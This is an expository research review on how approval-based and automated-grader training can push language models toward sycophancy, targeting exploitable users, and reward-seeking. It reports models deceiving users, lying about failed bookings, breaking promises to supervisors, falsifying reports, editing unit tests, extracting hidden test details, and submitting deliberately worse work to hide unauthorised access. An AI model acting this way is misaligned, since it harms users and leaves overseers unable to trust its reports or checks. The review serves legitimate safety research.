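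Early evidence that preference training contributes to this came from Sharma and colleagues in 2023. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, they found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against a learned preference model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Shapira and colleagues explain how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the trained model.

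They start with a model that agrees with a false belief some of the time. If training maximises a learned reward $r$ with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)},$$

where $k$ is higher when the penalty is weaker and training pursues the reward harder. Agreement becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own responses, it goes together with high values of $e^{k\,r(x,y)}$.

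Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 60% of comparisons, and all agreeing answers are equally good. A standard reward model then scores agreement higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Each unit of optimization pressure $k$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that began by agreeing 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time at $k = 1$ and 65% at $k = 5$. A model that began by agreeing 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time at $k = 5$. If raters instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, training to $k = 5$ would reduce agreement from 20% to about 3%.

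Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

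The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning on human preferences.

This is strong evidence that approval *can* reward a system for making its answers depend on the user's beliefs. But for most of the prompts in the study, the reward favoured correcting the user. Whether approval pushes towards agreement depends on what raters prefer in each kind of case.

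Sycophancy may also need only a very shallow model of the instructor. A system has to recognise which answer the user favours, and if the prompt contains "I think the answer is X", it can copy X. It can rely on raters' frequent preference for agreement without predicting how this particular user would react to disagreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that the bias can favour opposite opinions on the same topic, depending on which one the user expresses. A more demanding test would compare a system's responses to two people who hold the same false belief but react differently to correction.

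### Picking out the users who can be exploited

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the clearest test so far of whether training on approval rewards a system for telling people apart. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk with simulated users, each played by another language model that rated the responses from 1 to 10. They then trained the model with the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process with new conversations.

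The researchers used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users with problems such as gambling or smoking talked to a therapy chatbot. In the second, the assistant tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics.

When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, although it had shown almost none at the start. The therapy chatbot encouraged addictions and theft. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, an example of the deceptive inflation Lang and colleagues describe, and sometimes tried to talk them out of the trip instead. These results show that training on approval can reward serious deception, but a system that treats every user this way needs only a model of the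 average rater.

The researchers then changed the mix of users in the therapy conversations. Exploitable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful wishes, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation came with a short profile, which suggested that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

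Because only 2% of users were exploitable, a chatbot that encouraged everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%. It could get the highest score only by treating the two groups differently, as with the candid and reassuring reports. Such a small group can still have a large influence on training. If the good examples are the top-rated sixteenth of conversations (6.25%), and the exploitable users give the highest ratings, those users could supply nearly a third of the examples.

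Williams and colleagues also tested the trained model on pairs of users who were almost identical except for their character traits, a setup close to the earlier test for the use limit. The model advised the independent user well and the gullible one badly, so the difference in treatment came from what it had read about the person.

### What the model used to tell them apart

The word "gullible" is an unusually direct clue, so the researchers tried others, with equal numbers of exploitable and ordinary users. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with exploitable users liking red and the others blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so it tried harmful responses less often.

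Another version had no profile, and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled with only one turn but had no trouble with two. In the hardest version, the opening messages were identical, and the model had to infer the kind of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the other group.

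The colour experiment shows that a model needs little understanding of people to target them. It can learn that people who mention red give high ratings for encouragement without representing anything about trust, dependence or addiction. As in the dispute over chimpanzees, learning a fact about behaviour need not involve a model of minds. The version with identical openings is better evidence of something like an instructor model, because the model had to judge from what each person said how that person would respond. In both versions, training made the model's behaviour depend on the person as well as on the request.

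The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning privately before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the profile. Some of this reasoning included explicit plans to manipulate people, supposedly for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, so these passages don't show whether the model was planning around the user or had merely acquired a habit.

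Targeting of exploitable users is also hard to detect with tests that give every model the same general questions. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests contained none of the clues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

In this experiment, the researchers decided how exploitable users would rate harmful advice, and in most versions they included a clue that identified those users. The results support the premises that a policy can score higher by using facts about the instructor and that training can find such a policy. They do not show how often real users differ in this way in what they approve of, or how reliably real messages reveal the difference. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of exploitable users would be enough, and their result at 2% supports this,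 but the study included no real users.

### When somebody else does the rating

In those simulations, the person who asked for help also gave the score. Companies often pay annotators to rate responses instead, and Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate a response. Without it, the model can't adapt to that annotator's weaknesses and can only learn what works on annotators in general. The more training relies on these ratings, the less incentive the model has to tell individual raters apart.

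In an experiment with real people, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. If the model knew nothing about the annotators, it could mislead them by modelling only the average rater. Annotators also change from one moment to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check preference data for bias caused by the rater's own state, rather than by the response agreeing with the user's belief. A system that never learns whether the annotator was tired or irritable can absorb this bias only as an average.

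When paid annotators rate the responses, training still rewards the system for finding out what the user believes if the annotators like responses that support the user. The user's beliefs then affect the score through the annotator's opinion of the exchange, not through the user's own reaction.

Annotators sometimes write the prompts as well as rate the answers, as they did for one of Anthropic's early datasets. Their prompts can then contain clues to how they will rate, and Williams and colleagues regard this arrangement as closer to their own simulations. Shapira and colleagues expect it to produce more sycophancy, because an annotator who holds a mistaken belief may put it into the prompt and then prefer an answer that affirms it, whereas a separate annotator might not make the same mistake. This is a conjecture they have not tested. A direct test would have the prompt writers and a separate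 group rate the same responses to the same prompts, train one model on each set of ratings, and compare how often the two models endorse false beliefs.

When developers train on users' clicks, the person who gives the instructions is again the person who grades the result, now on a much larger scale. Anything the analyst has typed could then help the assistant predict how she will click. If the assistant also remembers earlier conversations, it has months of such clues, including how she took each piece of bad news.

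## When the reward is an automatic check

If a program scores the assistant by comparing the repaired file with the database, instead of using the analyst's click, the assistant gains nothing from predicting her reaction. Training on this score would not push it to model her in more detail, so training on results does not always have that effect.

### The task and the source of the score

In a conversation published in 2021, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, discussed what makes an AI system model people. Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on what its designers want it to do, and much less on where the training feedback comes from. A system for sales or marketing needs to know about customers however its designers score it, while a system for physics needs to know very little about anyone.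 He gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of scientific work without human models. He also thought that some incentive to model people always remains, because a system needs some information about their preferences to do anything they like.

Garrabrant pointed out that when people judge how a system reasons about physics, their judgements give it information about them, even though physics itself does not. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He said that results can be fairly independent of humans and can be scored by an automatic function. But there seems to be no correct way to judge the reasoning steps that is independent of humans, so a system trained on such judgements will pick up information about the people who made them. He guessed that feedback on the steps might multiply the information about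 humans in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up) and increase it by about 1% in a sales system.

This makes it hard to blame drift on outcome-based training as such. A row count and an analyst's click both score the outcome, but the assistant can learn about the analyst's reactions only from the click. A reviewer who marks every step of the repair would give it more information about people than the row count does, even though process feedback is supposed to be the more careful method. The assistant might learn which explanations reassure reviewers. Both men still saw a danger in leaving this feedback out, since the system could then reach its results by a process nobody would have accepted, and neither concluded that designers should avoid judging the steps.

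The conversation offered arguments but no experiments, and its examples fit language models imperfectly. AlphaFold never had much information about people, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about them before anyone scores its results. An automatic check can avoid rewarding the use of that knowledge, but it can't remove it.

### What there is to know about a check

An automatic check has its own quirks, and knowing them can raise the assistant's reward a lot. Suppose the program compares only the file's orders from 1, 15 and 31 March with the database. Repairing the script properly is difficult and works 70% of the time. An assistant that knows which days the program inspects could copy just those orders into the file by hand and would pass 95% of the time (the numbers are again invented). Knowing the three days raises its expected reward by 0.25, about three times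 as much as knowing the analyst's mood did under an approval reward.

If the program instead picks three days at random after the assistant has finished, there are 4,495 possible choices, so a file with only three days in it would almost never pass. So how much the assistant gains from knowing how the check works depends on how the developer built it.

An assistant could learn to exploit the check in two ways. If every training task used the same three days, a fixed habit of copying them would be enough. If the checks differed from task to task, the assistant would do better by working out what each one was likely to inspect. An assistant that does this is reward-seeking, because it acts on its beliefs about the grader. If those beliefs changed, its behaviour should change too, while an assistant with the fixed habit would go on copying the same three days.

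### Setting two beliefs against each other

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) turned this difference into a test. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. A model that does what the grader rewards and a model that does what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, a tester has to change what the model believes about the grader.

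Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would be the easiest test, but a capable model may not believe an odd claim about its own training, or it may recognise that it is being tested and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It appeared to pass, but its reasoning was what the test was meant to detect.

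The researchers therefore changed the beliefs of the model under study through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where some claim was true. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher marks for list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) than for ordinary loops. They then trained the model under study on these documents as normal text. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

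Changing one belief still leaves the model's motive ambiguous. If the model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be seeking a higher score, or it may have concluded that users probably like them too, because a sensible grader would reward what users want. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from documents that EU law preferred list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions.

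Their solution was to put the two beliefs in conflict. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants list comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. A model that writes list comprehensions in the first case and loops in the second can't be doing so to please users. With $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the other party, $f$ for a feature of the code and $\neg f$ for its alternative, the measure is

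$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of valid answers that have feature $f$. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the other party and 0 for one that ignores both. For most comparisons the researchers converted the two shares to log-odds before subtracting, because a feature that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to become more common.

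The other parties were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, invented EU laws. The features were the choices between list comprehensions and loops, between single and double quotation marks, and between two ways of handling errors. The researchers chose matters of style with no correct answer so that following the grader would not also mean writing better code.

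To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. The test mostly identified the right party. On short Python problems, for example, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed over list comprehensions. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did and the training was too weak to reverse this. The copies learned their preferences from a fairly small set of examples, and preferences may form differently in a long training run.

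### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced. They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of reinforcement learning aimed at making the model more capable. None had gone through safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 versions, one for every combination of feature, pair of parties and direction of disagreement, and tested their coding style on 14 sets of tasks.

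Averaged over these tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against the leadership, changed comparatively little. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints responded more strongly to any document about anyone's wishes. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller or uncertain on two other sets, one of them realistic programming exercises. The researchers concluded that neither longer reasoning nor better absorption of the documents adequately explained the trend.

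The comparisons without the grader matter for the question of drift because users are the nearest thing to an instructor in these documents. If training on automatic checks had made the model follow its instructors' wishes more closely, its sensitivity to users' preferences should have risen relative to its sensitivity to EU law, but it rose little. The measure is relative, so it could miss a rise in sensitivity to both. It also covers only what users in general prefer, so it wouldn't detect a better model of one user's moods or habits.

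Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers next tested the model's honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The model was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

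| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher under the first belief than under the second, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and then used the tool. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify figures in a regulatory report.

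The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in most runs. A natural reading is that it already behaved as though the grader rewarded completion. Its good behaviour when it believed the grader rewarded honesty is not very reassuring, because it came from a belief that somebody could change again.

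The evidence of an increase comes from only one training run of one family of models, and it covers short tasks, three features of style and one of honesty. The experiment doesn't show what the same test would find after the safety training OpenAI gave o3 before releasing it. Changing beliefs through documents is also an imperfect method. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, and in some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned, so a small gap may mean only that they didn't recall the belief. Training on the documents could also have altered the models in other ways. One document set may have been more convincing than another, though this can't explain a rise between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

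### Does learning to cheat make a model care about graders in general?

An assistant that learns to delete failing tests may have learned only that trick. Højmark and colleagues could investigate this possibility because Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, however the model got it to pass, and both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem.

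On short Python problems, the first of these models, a version of gpt-oss-120b, had moved much further towards the grader than the second, a version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Over the three comparisons that included the grader, the average gap for list comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its gpt-oss-120b model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits this difference.

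The documents never mentioned editing tests, which is unrelated to a preference for list comprehensions. The models seem to have learned something broader than one trick, which is to do whatever the grader wants. In the export example, an assistant rewarded for copying three days' orders into a file might pay more attention to any other sign of what its grader likes. The Kimi result shows that the size of this effect can vary greatly between models. On one of the four sets of tasks, Kimi's gaps were reversed, though with wide margins of error.

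This is also the best evidence that an automatic check can cause drift without anyone's approval. Training on unit tests made the model's code depend more on what it believed about the grader. Turner argued that training need not make a model pursue reward, but allowed for something like this in models that already have thoughts about reward. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't show whether these models pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

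### Reading a model's reasoning about its grader

The o3 run also produced a large amount of written reasoning, which OpenAI used in a March 2026 post to study *metagaming*. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character should do. The post uses the term for a language model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about who is watching, or doesn't know whether it is in training, in a test or working for a customer.

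Metagaming became more common during this part of o3's training, in tests of both alignment and difficult engineering work. The model also searched more often for a grader among the files it could reach, and more often used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. In a task about falsifying logs, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in that task.

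Another comparison suggests that the reasoning depended on what was at stake. OpenAI gave the model a quiz and told it that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Over training, the model showed increasing awareness of being evaluated. When the prompt instead said that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment, it showed no such increase, although it was being evaluated in both cases.

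Safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the share of samples with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% at the end of this stage to 58.3% in the released model. On the log task it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsified logs and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The large fall on the log task could mean that the model had learned to be honest for its own reasons, which would be good news, or that it had learned not to write these thoughts down. According to the post, OpenAI was still trying to tell which. Metagaming seems rare in everyday use, since reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses that OpenAI sampled.

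Counting such passages requires somebody to decide what lies outside the story, and one critic argued that the concept of metagaming gives no way to decide this. Suppose two people write almost the same task, but one thinks the model shouldn't consider how its answer will be marked and the other expects it to. The same reasoning is metagaming in the first case and ordinary diligence in the second, and the model, which sees only text, can't find out which case it is in without thinking about the author.

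The critic's main example was a transcript in which the model had to say whether a passage was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model tried to recall which dataset the question came from and what answer its creators would have counted as correct. The critic found the wording just as obscure and settled on an answer in the same way, by looking up the paper behind the dataset. In the critic's view, the researchers had blamed the model for their own ambiguous wording.

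One of the post's authors replied that they had chosen this transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can become, not as a typical case or as evidence of bad intent. The author agreed that the post should have explained this and that the concept needs a better definition. But other transcripts are much clearer. In one, the model's reasoning considers whether hidden tests will catch how it got round a requirement. The author also pointed out that the post describes metagaming as not harmful in itself, and that the researchers had looked for a generally malicious personality in the model and found none.

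The critic is right about the hard cases, and they matter for the question of drift. When the analyst asks an obscure question, the assistant is inferring the task's goal if it reasons about what she meant, and modelling the grader if it reasons about what answer the marking program will accept. On a benchmark, the person who wrote the question usually also wrote the answer key, so a single line of reasoning can do both. A count of passages about hidden intentions will therefore mix the two.

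The experiments with conflicting beliefs don't have this weakness, because they measure what the model does when the grader and the user want different things. The critic accepted that models adapt to what they believe graders want, at least in some settings, but disputed how far this extends. In the critic's daily work, a recent OpenAI model almost never tried to cheat. The critic also used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose annoying stylistic habits seemed like fixed reflexes because they persisted even after a user explained that they weren't wanted. The critic suggested that models pursue a score when a task looks like it will be graded, and behave differently otherwise. The author replied that other people do find their coding assistants cheating fairly regularly in ordinary use.

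The two disagree partly about whose experience is typical, and neither can settle that by describing their own. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so their results are compatible with an assistant that studies the grader during a programming test but simply helps the analyst with her export. Developers could test the critic's suggestion by giving a model the same job twice, once as a conversation and once as a task with a visible score.

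### Signs inside the model

A model that no longer writes about its grader may still represent it. Højmark and colleagues summarise the relevant findings from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the company's tests of the model. Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in writing about what a grader would probably check. Anthropic also monitored the network's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the reinforcement learning episodes it sampled, including cases where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

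According to Højmark and colleagues, the second card reports that Anthropic used probes to show that Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from those that were hard to cheat in. This difference grew over training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, but Anthropic also steered the model against its representation of the grader, directly altering its internal activity to weaken that pattern. The model's behaviour changed, and its training reward fell.

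If thinking about the grader had been helping the model score, we would expect reward to fall, as it did. This fits the second premise of the argument for drift, that a policy scores higher if it uses facts about the instructor, except that here the facts are about the grader. But steering can also lower reward by disrupting the network in general, so the finding is stronger if equally forceful steering in an unrelated direction lowers reward less. Some thought about the grader may also be legitimate, as when a programmer reads the tests to find out what the software is supposed to do. We can't tell from the lower reward how much of the fall came from less cheating and how much from understanding the task less well.

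Other evidence shows what a model may do with its knowledge of a grader. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on what Anthropic calls "unverbalized grader awareness" and on a case in which the model covered up its access to the correct answers. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model gained this access without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious to anyone who checked. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

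The Mythos case also shows that a model can still consider people when its answers can be checked automatically. An automatic comparison with the correct answers would have given a perfect solution full marks, but the model submitted a worse one because it had considered how the result would look to a person.

### Towards the grader

With an automatic check, the drift we have evidence for is towards the grader. The grader in Højmark and colleagues' main experiments is a program, and the late checkpoint followed it against the wishes of users and the company's leadership. A system trained this way could keep the use limit for the analyst while tailoring its work to the check.

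Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie might not be safe from this. It is limited in how it models minds but not in how it models technology, so it could learn everything about a program that compares orders with a database. Some of the dangers Yudkowsky had in mind, such as skilled manipulation of the programmers, would still be less likely, because knowing which days a program inspects is little help in deceiving a person about anything else.

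Some automatic graders still reflect human judgement. A developer can have a language model mark each answer against a written list of criteria. To predict the mark, an assistant must predict the judgement of a system that learned from human text, and that system may have weaknesses similar to a human rater's. Even a plain unit test reflects what its author thought worth testing, so an assistant that guesses which cases a busy programmer would have left out is modelling a person to predict what the test checks. Shah's point about the task also applies here, since a check on whether customers bought something would reward knowledge of customers even though no customer gave a rating.

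The grader can also change. Suppose a company trains a model first on code checks and then on users' clicks. A model that had learned only to edit test files couldn't use that trick in the second stage, but one that had learned to work out what the grader rewards and supply it, as the results for gpt-oss-120b suggest a model can, could apply the same skill to users. Højmark and colleagues treated users only as a rival to the grader, never as the grader itself, so their experiments leave open whether a model that had learned to work out what a program rewards would then do the same with people.

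## What richer modelling costs and how much it returns

A model that has learned to work out what a program rewards will gain from doing the same with people only if it can judge them accurately enough. The argument for drift assumes that no equally large disadvantage offsets this gain, but one such disadvantage arises whenever the assistant misjudges the analyst.

### How accurate a reading has to be

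In the mood case, knowing whether the analyst was calm or stressed raised average approval from 0.84 to 0.92. Suppose instead that the assistant reads her mood correctly with probability $q$, whichever mood she is in, and always acts on its reading. When it is right, approval still averages 0.92. When it is wrong, it reassures calm analysts and is candid with stressed ones, which earns $0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.72$. Its average approval is therefore

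$$0.92q + 0.72(1-q) = 0.72 + 0.20q.$$

This beats ignoring her mood only when $q$ is above 0.6. An assistant that is right 55% of the time earns 0.83, slightly less than one that ignores mood, while one that is right 80% of the time earns 0.88. More generally, if a correct reading gains $g$ over ignoring the person and a wrong one loses $l$, the break-even accuracy is $l/(g+l)$. Here $g$ is 0.08 and $l$ is 0.12, which gives 0.6.

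The break-even point rises when the state is rare. If only 2% of analysts were stressed, the assistant would have to be right about 95% of the time, because nearly all its mistakes would fall on calm people who wanted the candid report. The model that Williams and colleagues trained singled out the 2% of users who were exploitable, but each of those users came with a profile that revealed this, and real users rarely supply such a clear clue.

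Overall accuracy can also mislead. In the original case, an assistant that assumes every analyst is calm is correct for 80% of them but gains nothing from it.

Training should teach the assistant to ignore readings of the person that are too poor to help, since acting on them lowers its average score. But a system without that feedback can do worse by tailoring its message than by treating everyone alike. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals written by language models. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study, so in the first, even perfectly accurate readings would not have made tailoring worthwhile.

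### Computation, length and distraction

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it writes, whichever facts about the analyst it tracks. Inferring her mood without writing about it therefore adds almost no computation. If the model writes out its reasoning about her, it uses more computation and may lose points in training if the developer penalizes long answers. In a small network, facts about people may also take up capacity that could hold facts about scripts and databases.

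If all of this is equivalent to losing $c$ points of score, the break-even accuracy in the mood case becomes

$$q > 0.6 + 5c.$$

A cost of 0.03 raises it to 75%. At a cost of 0.08, even perfect knowledge of her mood would bring no net gain.

Thinking about the person can also distract the assistant from the job. The coding agent that Zhou and colleagues tested with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved fewer tasks once it could search its user's past sessions. How much this discourages modelling the person depends on how the work is scored. If the assistant focuses on the analyst's temper and drops a row from the file, a program that compares every row with the database will deduct points, but the analyst may still approve the file because she looks only at the first screen. The risk of distraction therefore discourages modelling less under an approval reward, which also gives the assistant a stronger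 incentive to model her.

### A model of people that already exists

The main objection to relying on these obstacles is that a language model has overcome most of them before reinforcement learning starts. Inferring who is writing, and what state they are in, helps the model predict human text. Reinforcement learning then only has to connect these existing representations to the model's behaviour.

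A simplified assistant shows how little this can take. Let $m$ be 1 if the network reads the analyst as stressed and 0 otherwise, and suppose the assistant sends the reassuring report with probability $\sigma(b + wm)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The number $w$ is the strength of the link between her mood and the report. It starts at zero, so the assistant sends the reassuring report with the same probability $p$ to everyone. With $J$ for average approval, the effect of a small increase in $w$ is

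$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = p(1-p)\,(0.20q - 0.12).$$

This is positive exactly when $q$ is above 0.6, the same break-even accuracy as before. If earlier training on text has supplied a reading that is right 80% of the time, reinforcement learning can produce drift by adjusting only $w$. Without such a reading, training has to build one, and changing $w$ brings no benefit until it does. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the link also grows slowly if the assistant hardly ever sends the reassuring report.

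Real networks are far more complicated, so in practice it matters how accurately they already model people. An early forum post, *Language Models Model Us*, found that gpt-3.5-turbo could accurately infer demographic facts about people from essays they had written. The model was asked for these facts, so the result doesn't show that it tracks them while doing something else.

Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for this tracking by training probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat. They reported accuracies between 94% and 98%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared these scores with a *floor*, the accuracy that a simple classifier reaches from the text alone. Garg's classifier, which counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversation, scored between 92% and 98%, and every probe's accuracy fell within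 its margin of error.

The conversations came from role-play written to reveal the attribute, so it could be identified from the words alone. Garg concludes that the probes can't show whether the model represents its user. The same method gave a much clearer result for probes that detect whether a statement is true. These were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations. The probes scored 97% while the text classifier scored 49%, which is chance, so wording could not explain the probes' success.

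Garg's result weakens the evidence that Llama-2-Chat forms a rich picture of its user, but it gives little reason to worry less about drift. If counting words is enough to identify someone's age or education, a policy can respond to these facts without forming one. The more important uncertainty is whether ordinary users reveal as much about themselves as people playing a role.

Two other studies go beyond probing by linking what a model represents about its user to how it behaves. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its internal activity. They report that the decoders did better than asking the model directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internals. In one of their examples, a model infers that a user is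 paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. A forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, describes a smaller experiment of the same kind, in which steering a model's activity towards the user's true age group made it better at reporting that age, and steering it away made it worse.

In the analyst's case, mood matters more than age. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that probes could read the emotion in a user's message more accurately than the models could name it when asked, although the gap narrowed in larger models. An angry message usually contains angry words, so Garg's objection could apply to a high score on its own. But the probes also did better on models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, than on models trained only to predict text. The messages were the same, so wording alone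 can't explain the improvement. Training after text prediction seems able to sharpen a reading of emotion that the model already had.

A model that recognises someone's mood may still be unable to predict their reaction. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes a study that asked language models to infer people's beliefs, desires, emotions and trust from a dialogue, and then to predict how the dialogue would continue from those inferences alone. The models could identify the mental states but could not use them to predict what came next. An approval reward favours an assistant that can predict reactions. One that correctly labels the analyst "stressed" gets no extra reward until it has also learned that stressed analysts dislike hearing about last month's file. Training on her clicks could teach it that link directly, without teaching it to predict people in general.

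### What reinforcement learning teaches about minds

If training on results tends to build a general understanding of people, it should do so most easily when a model is rewarded for answering questions about what people believe. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using three collections of questions about who knows or believes what. HiToM consists of stories built from templates, in which characters enter rooms, leave and move objects. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, so some miss what the others say. ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult for language models.

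The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format. Sarangi and Salam trained a separate copy on each combination of the three collections, with 900 examples from each collection. They tested all seven copies on questions of the same kinds and on two kinds that none had trained on: questions about a different collection of stories called OpenToM, and FANToM questions answered with a list of characters instead of a yes or no.

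| Test | Untrained model, reasoning step by step | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, yes-or-no questions | 27.0% | 91.5% (trained on FANToM) |
| HiToM | 44.4% | 82.9% (trained on HiToM) |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% (trained on ExploreToM) |
| OpenToM, new stories | 59.2% | 56.9% to 61.8% (all seven copies) |
| FANToM, list questions | 43.0% | 40.9% to 45.9% (all seven copies) |

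Scores rose sharply on familiar questions but hardly changed on new ones. The list questions are especially informative because they cover the same conversations and the same gaps in people's knowledge as the yes-or-no questions, so a model that had learned to track who knew what should have been able to answer both.

Results on the HiToM benchmark suggest what the model learned instead. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the ball is, and a fourth-order question asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks it is. The untrained model did worse on the higher orders, as a person would. A copy trained on orders one to three scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Another copy, trained only on fourth-order questions, fell from 65.8% to 35.0% on first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam think the copies exploited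 regularities in the templates that become more useful at higher orders. A model that had really learned to follow nested beliefs would probably not do worst on the simplest questions.

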